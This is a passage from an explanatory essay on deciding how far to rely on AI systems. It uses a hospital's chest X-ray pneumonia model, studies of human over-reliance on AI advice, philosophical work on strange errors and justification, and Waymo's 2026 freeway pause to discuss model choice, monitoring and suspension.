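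This calculation assumes that a radiologist is available. On a night shift without one, the alternative might be a ward doctor who is right about 60% of portable images. The model's 68% would then be an improvement, though an uncertain one because it comes from only 100 images. If a radiologist reads the night's images the next morning and catches three quarters of the model's errors, 24 of the 32 errors per 100 images would last only a few hours. That might be acceptable if the night doctor uses the model to decide whether to start antibiotics, which the radiologist can stop in the morning, but much less so if the doctor uses it to decide whom to send home.

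### Choosing between two models

Suppose another supplier offers a model that is correct on 92% of images from either scanner. The current model's accuracy is 0.98 − 0.30s, where s is the share of portable scans, so the two are equally accurate when s is 20%.

| Share of portable scans | Current model | Rival model | Current model for fixed scans, rival for portable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 92% | 97.4% |
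| 20% | 92% | 92% | 96.8% |
| 30% | 89% | 92% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 86% | 92% | 95.6% |

If the hospital can buy only one model and is sure that the share will stay at 10%, it should keep the current one. If it instead sees a 30% chance of the share rising to 40%, the expected share is 19% and the current model's expected accuracy is 92.3%, still 0.3 points higher than the rival's. But for that small average gain, the hospital would be accepting a 30% chance of 86% accuracy. If it has decided that accuracy must not fall below 90%, it should buy the rival. If the chance of a rise were only 5%, the rival's expected accuracy would be about 2.5 points lower than the current model's, and the hospital might reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the loss.

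When one kind of error does more harm than another, the choice between models can reverse even if the share of portable images is certain. Suppose the models make these errors on 1,000 images, 10% of them portable, and a missed pneumonia does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

| Model | Missed pneumonias | False alarms | All errors | Harm, in false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 10 | 40 | 50 | 240 |
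| Rival | 2 | 78 | 80 | 118 |

The rival makes 30 more errors but causes about half the harm. It remains the better choice as long as a missed pneumonia is at least five times as bad as a false alarm, so the hospital doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

The hospital could also buy both models and use each for the scanner on which it does better. A buyer who compares only overall accuracy would miss this option, but it is more accurate than either model alone at every mix of scanners, as the last column of the accuracy table shows. It costs more, and it works only if staff record which scanner took each image.

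### Mistakes that no person would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that when deciding whether to rely on a system, the kind of mistake it makes matters as well as the harm the mistake does. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if it strikes people who know the right answer as wildly wrong. Attackers can produce such errors on purpose, but the errors also happen by accident.

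In the paper's main example, an oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system says the opposite. The oncologist gets 95% of such judgements right, and the system gets 99% right. If their errors are independent, the system is right in about 84% of their disagreements. Someone who judged only by success rates would therefore side with the system.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that success rates don't settle which answer is better justified. They build on Humphreys's point that one egregious mistake can outweigh a good success rate. His example is Roger, who is nearly always right about which photographs show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. We can usually ignore what human experts' errors are like, because we make similar ones and have a rough idea of how bad they get, but we have to find out what a machine-learning system's errors are like.

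This is a good reason to examine a system's errors, but it doesn't show that the oncologist's answer is more likely to be right. Strangeness matters to the hospital's decision if it makes errors more harmful or harder to catch. Suppose a strange error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the oncologist makes only ordinary ones. The oncologist's 50 errors do 50 units of harm. The system's 10 errors do 46 units if four of them are strange and 55 if five are. So the system could do more harm despite making fewer errors, but only if nearly half of them were strange.

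Some strange errors, such as labelling a patient a hippopotamus, are easy to catch if a person reads the output before anyone acts on it. Others, such as a diagnosis of meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour, would get past a doctor who didn't already know the answer. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think strange errors are most likely when a system chooses among many possible labels, and they doubt that an answer can be wildly wrong when there are only two. I'm less sure about the two-label case, because a radiologist would surely find it strange if the pneumonia model classified a completely clouded lung as clear.

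Humphreys suggested limiting how strange a model's errors can be. Scientists would agree on a scale of how far an answer is from the truth, and would count a model as reliable only if no input could push its answer beyond a set distance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite test can show that a model will always stay within the limit, and that enforcing it could mean giving up accurate models for less accurate ones. They hope that a theory of what causes strange errors will eventually help people prevent them. A blog reply, *The strangest error*, questions whether such a theory is possible and predicts that new strange errors will appear as people eliminate old ones.

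The hospital can reduce the damage without waiting for a theory, by restricting what the system can do on its own. If the model can move a patient up the queue for a radiologist but can't discharge anyone, even its strangest error has limited consequences. Rathkopf and Heinrichs add that strange errors will cause some harm that nobody could have foreseen, so injured patients should be able to get compensation without proving that someone was to blame. They don't excuse developers or hospitals that test carelessly or hide the risk from patients.

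### Accurate advice and poor decisions

A model that only advises doctors can help or harm only through the decisions those doctors make. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, uses this point to argue against the view that accuracy makes explanations unnecessary. If people ignore good advice or follow bad advice, a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions.

Buijsman takes one example from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which defines appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. According to Buijsman, the system was 86% accurate, but people who saw its advice were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without it. When they disagreed with the system, they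 kept their own answer 72% of the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 86% of the advice had been right and people had switched in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by about 8.5 points. Either they tended to switch in the wrong cases, or the system did worse on the reviews they saw than in general. Researchers sometimes choose hard cases. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), which used the same kind of task, the model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews, although a simple model in earlier work had been right about 87% of the time. If Schemmer and colleagues also chose hard cases, their result is weak evidence of how much people would gain from advice that was right 86% of the time. The 1.6-point difference is also small.

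People can rely on a system too much as well as too little. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. He built the applications from a survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had an AI system that was 85% accurate, and others had one that was 75% accurate. They all knew how accurate their system was, yet those with the better system made less accurate decisions. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to follow the system automatically.

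Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, careful checking always reveals the right answer, and recruiters think it worth the effort only if the system has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. So they check the 75% system's answers and are always right, but they accept the 85% system's answers and are right only 85% of the time. The result depends on how accurate the checking is. If recruiters who checked were right only 80% of the time, those who followed the 85% system would do better.

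The experiment included a group of recruiters without AI, but this result compares two groups that had it, so it doesn't show that AI made recruiters worse than they would have been alone. The result is also a poor reason for the hospital to buy a less accurate model. The hospital could keep the more accurate one and encourage doctors to check it in other ways, such as having them record their own reading before they see the model's.

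In another study that Buijsman cites, 758 consultants worked on business tasks, some of them with GPT-4. On product innovation, those with GPT-4 performed 40% better than the control group. On a problem for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, their answers were 23% worse. A short training session in using GPT-4 seemed to increase the harm, from 16% worse without the training to 29% worse with it. The hospital therefore can't assume that training will solve the problem unless it has measured the effect.

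Telling people a model's accuracy helps them decide when to rely on it less than one might hope. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. But accuracy figures may be more useful than some explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment and found that people who knew the model's accuracy could better tell when its judgement would beat their own than people who saw highlighted words. The hospital could display the model's accuracy for the scanner used, 98% or 68%, beside each answer.

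Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people decide when to follow a system, but accepts that the usual methods have made little difference. More recent evidence is similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so explanations didn't measurably help them tell good advice from bad. In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers whether they were right or wrong. Over-reliance was lower when the answers cited sources. Buijsman also mentions a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce over-reliance.

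Buijsman concedes that this argument gives no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better decisions in practice. The Swedish breast-screening trial is such a case, because it measured how many cancers radiologists found with and without AI. A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale by comparing its doctors' decisions with and without the model.

### Including users and stakes in the assessment

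In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) criticize computational reliabilism, the view that outside evidence of reliability can justify belief in a computer's output. They argue that a belief comes from a computer and a person together, so the combination has to be reliable. If a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

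Their main example is a robot that maps radiation in buildings where police suspect a dirty bomb. Its map shows radiation from solid objects but can miss other sources, such as a contaminated laboratory. A police officer who doesn't know this could assume a blank area of the map is safe. Similarly, a new ward doctor who accepts every answer from the system will be right on 68% of portable images, while a radiologist who looks again at every portable image will probably be right on many more. The hospital can't predict from a supplier's accuracy figure which of these results it will get.

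Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. They compare this to a well-known example in which someone remembers that a bank is open on Saturdays and decides to come back then to pay in a cheque. If a delay would mean only a small fine, most of us would say this person knows the bank will be open, but if a delay would be disastrous, we might say they don't know and ought to check.

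The hospital can accept the practical advice without accepting the theory of knowledge behind it, because the inequality pcL > k already lowers the acceptable error rate as harm rises. If reliability itself depended on the harm an error could cause, a model would become less reliable whenever a sicker patient was scanned. It seems clearer to say that the model is 98% reliable in both cases, but that this is not enough for one of them.

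Most users can't assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a list of the system's main components, design choices, expected problems and the steps taken to deal with them. Certifiers would also examine how people use the system and how well their training prepares them for the system's limits. This could spare every hospital from repeating the same checks, but a certificate based on use by experienced radiologists would be little help to a ward that has none.

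Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), also distinguish the system alone from the system and its user together. They understand trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. An explanation can't make a finished model more accurate, but it might help a doctor catch a mistake. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a skin-cancer detector might find that its answer depended on pixels far from the mole, and reject that answer. Patients would then have more reason to trust the doctor and the detector together, because the doctor didn't fully trust the detector. Whether explanations help doctors in this way has to be tested, and the experiments on advice suggest that many don't.

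### Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A hospital may not need an explanation to establish that a system is reliable, but a patient may still be entitled to one. Buijsman argues that people need to know the reasoning behind a decision in order to challenge it. A patient can accept all the facts in their file and still object to how those facts were weighed. Some philosophers also think people need explanations to keep control of their lives, even if better explanations would not improve outcomes.

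In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) respond to the demand for explanations by arguing that people are owed a justification instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains why he gives blood but doesn't justify it, since he could go to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

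Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A method like LIME approximates the algorithm near Tom's case with a simpler formula. They argue that this approximation shows neither what produced his place in the queue nor whether he deserved it. Tom should instead hear moral reasons, such as how urgently each patient needs a kidney and how likely each transplant is to succeed.

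It also wouldn't be enough for Tom to understand the algorithm. If it lowered patients' chances because they drove a red sports car, understanding it would make people trust it less.

Their comparison with appeal courts is less convincing. Appeal judges usually ask whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what caused the decision. But Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter, so the cause is relevant when it gives people grounds to doubt the stated reasons. If the algorithm ranked Tom low because a clerk entered the wrong blood type, a sound general justification of the queue would not help him. He would need to see the data about him, and someone would have to correct the error and check that his place changed.

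A justification can also be tested against outcomes. If the hospital says it ranks patients by need and expected benefit, patients who are similar in both should have similar places in the queue. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health all rank above 50 younger Black patients in good health. That ranking would be hard to justify by need and benefit, whatever an explanation of the algorithm revealed. They admit that some people might defend such a result if a fair lottery had produced it, and they leave open how much weight to give a fair procedure relative to a fair outcome.

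They don't think every automated decision requires a justification. Justifying each trade by a stock-trading program would make little sense, but a justification is especially important when a decision distributes something scarce, such as organs. For cases in between, people could apply for one.

Buijsman agrees that what matters in the end is whether someone can explain the decision, and recommends giving opaque systems roles that make this possible. One health insurer lets an AI system approve claims automatically if they score highly enough. Employees judge the remaining claims without advice from the system, so a person can explain every rejection. Another system suggests which tests to run on patients who might have sepsis, and doctors base the diagnosis on the test results.

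In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read each image independently, and women had further tests if either one flagged a possible cancer. This avoids over-reliance because the radiologist doesn't depend on the AI's answer, but false alarms can add up. If each reader caught 80% of cancers and wrongly flagged 3% of healthy women, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 96% of cancers but flag about 6% of healthy women.

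### Waymo's freeway pause

An organisation can stop relying on a system in one setting and keep relying on it in others. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, did this in November 2026. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several of its cars had entered a freeway closed for construction, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept offering more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

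Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The incidents don't contradict that figure, because it measures injury crashes over all the miles the cars drove. If a car met a closed freeway once every 500,000 miles, the record would include about 540 closures. The cars could have mishandled all 540 without changing the 82% figure, as long as nobody was hurt.

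A narrow restriction seems a sensible response to such a failure. The incidents revealed a problem with freeway closures but gave much less reason to doubt the cars on city streets. Waymo also had good reason to extend the pause beyond California, since its cars would meet closures in other states too. But if the cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers face a higher risk until the pause ends, so a short pause to fix a specific fault is easier to defend than an indefinite one.

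### What to monitor and when to judge again

The hospital will not always get a warning as clear as a car driving into a closed freeway, and it cannot count on doctors to notice that the model has got worse. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw its answers without explanations relied on it just as much after the answers became less accurate.

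The share of portable scans is the easiest to monitor, because staff can count them without knowing any diagnoses. If the hospital tolerates a loss of 5 points, it should act before the share reaches 27%. It should also track how often doctors overrule the model and how often they are right when they do. If doctors stop overruling the model, either it has improved or they have stopped checking it.

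Staff also need to measure errors directly, by having a radiologist read a random sample of images, including some that the model called clear. Suppose the radiologist reads 200 images a month, and the hospital investigates whenever the model is wrong about nine or more. If the model is still right 98% of the time, the hospital will investigate needlessly in about 2% of months. If accuracy has fallen to 94%, there is about an 85% chance that the hospital will investigate in the first month. A smaller sample would take up less of the radiologist's time, but the same fall might go unnoticed for several months.

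Some changes call for a new judgement before anything goes wrong.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to do first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | A new version can have the same score but different weaknesses | Run both versions on the same images and examine the answers that differ |
| New users | They may accept errors that earlier users would have caught | Measure the decisions they make with the model |
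| New site | Its patients, scanners and mix of scans may differ | Test the model on that site's routine images |
| New purpose | Different errors may matter, or the same errors may do more harm | Work out the acceptable error rates again |

Comparing the old and new versions' answers takes little work and can reveal changes that their error rates don't. Two versions that are each wrong on 50 of the 1,000 test images could give the same answer on every image or different answers on as many as 100. If the two versions agree on every image, a full test is probably unnecessary, though the hospital should still monitor the new version's performance on new images.

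The hospital should decide in advance who can suspend the model and what will happen to the images if they do. Suppose the model handles 200 images a day and the remaining radiologists have time for only 60 more. Suspending it for portable scans alone would be manageable, but suspending it altogether would leave at least 140 images a day unread. Staff might then keep using a model they no longer had good reason to rely on, because they had no other way to get those images read.
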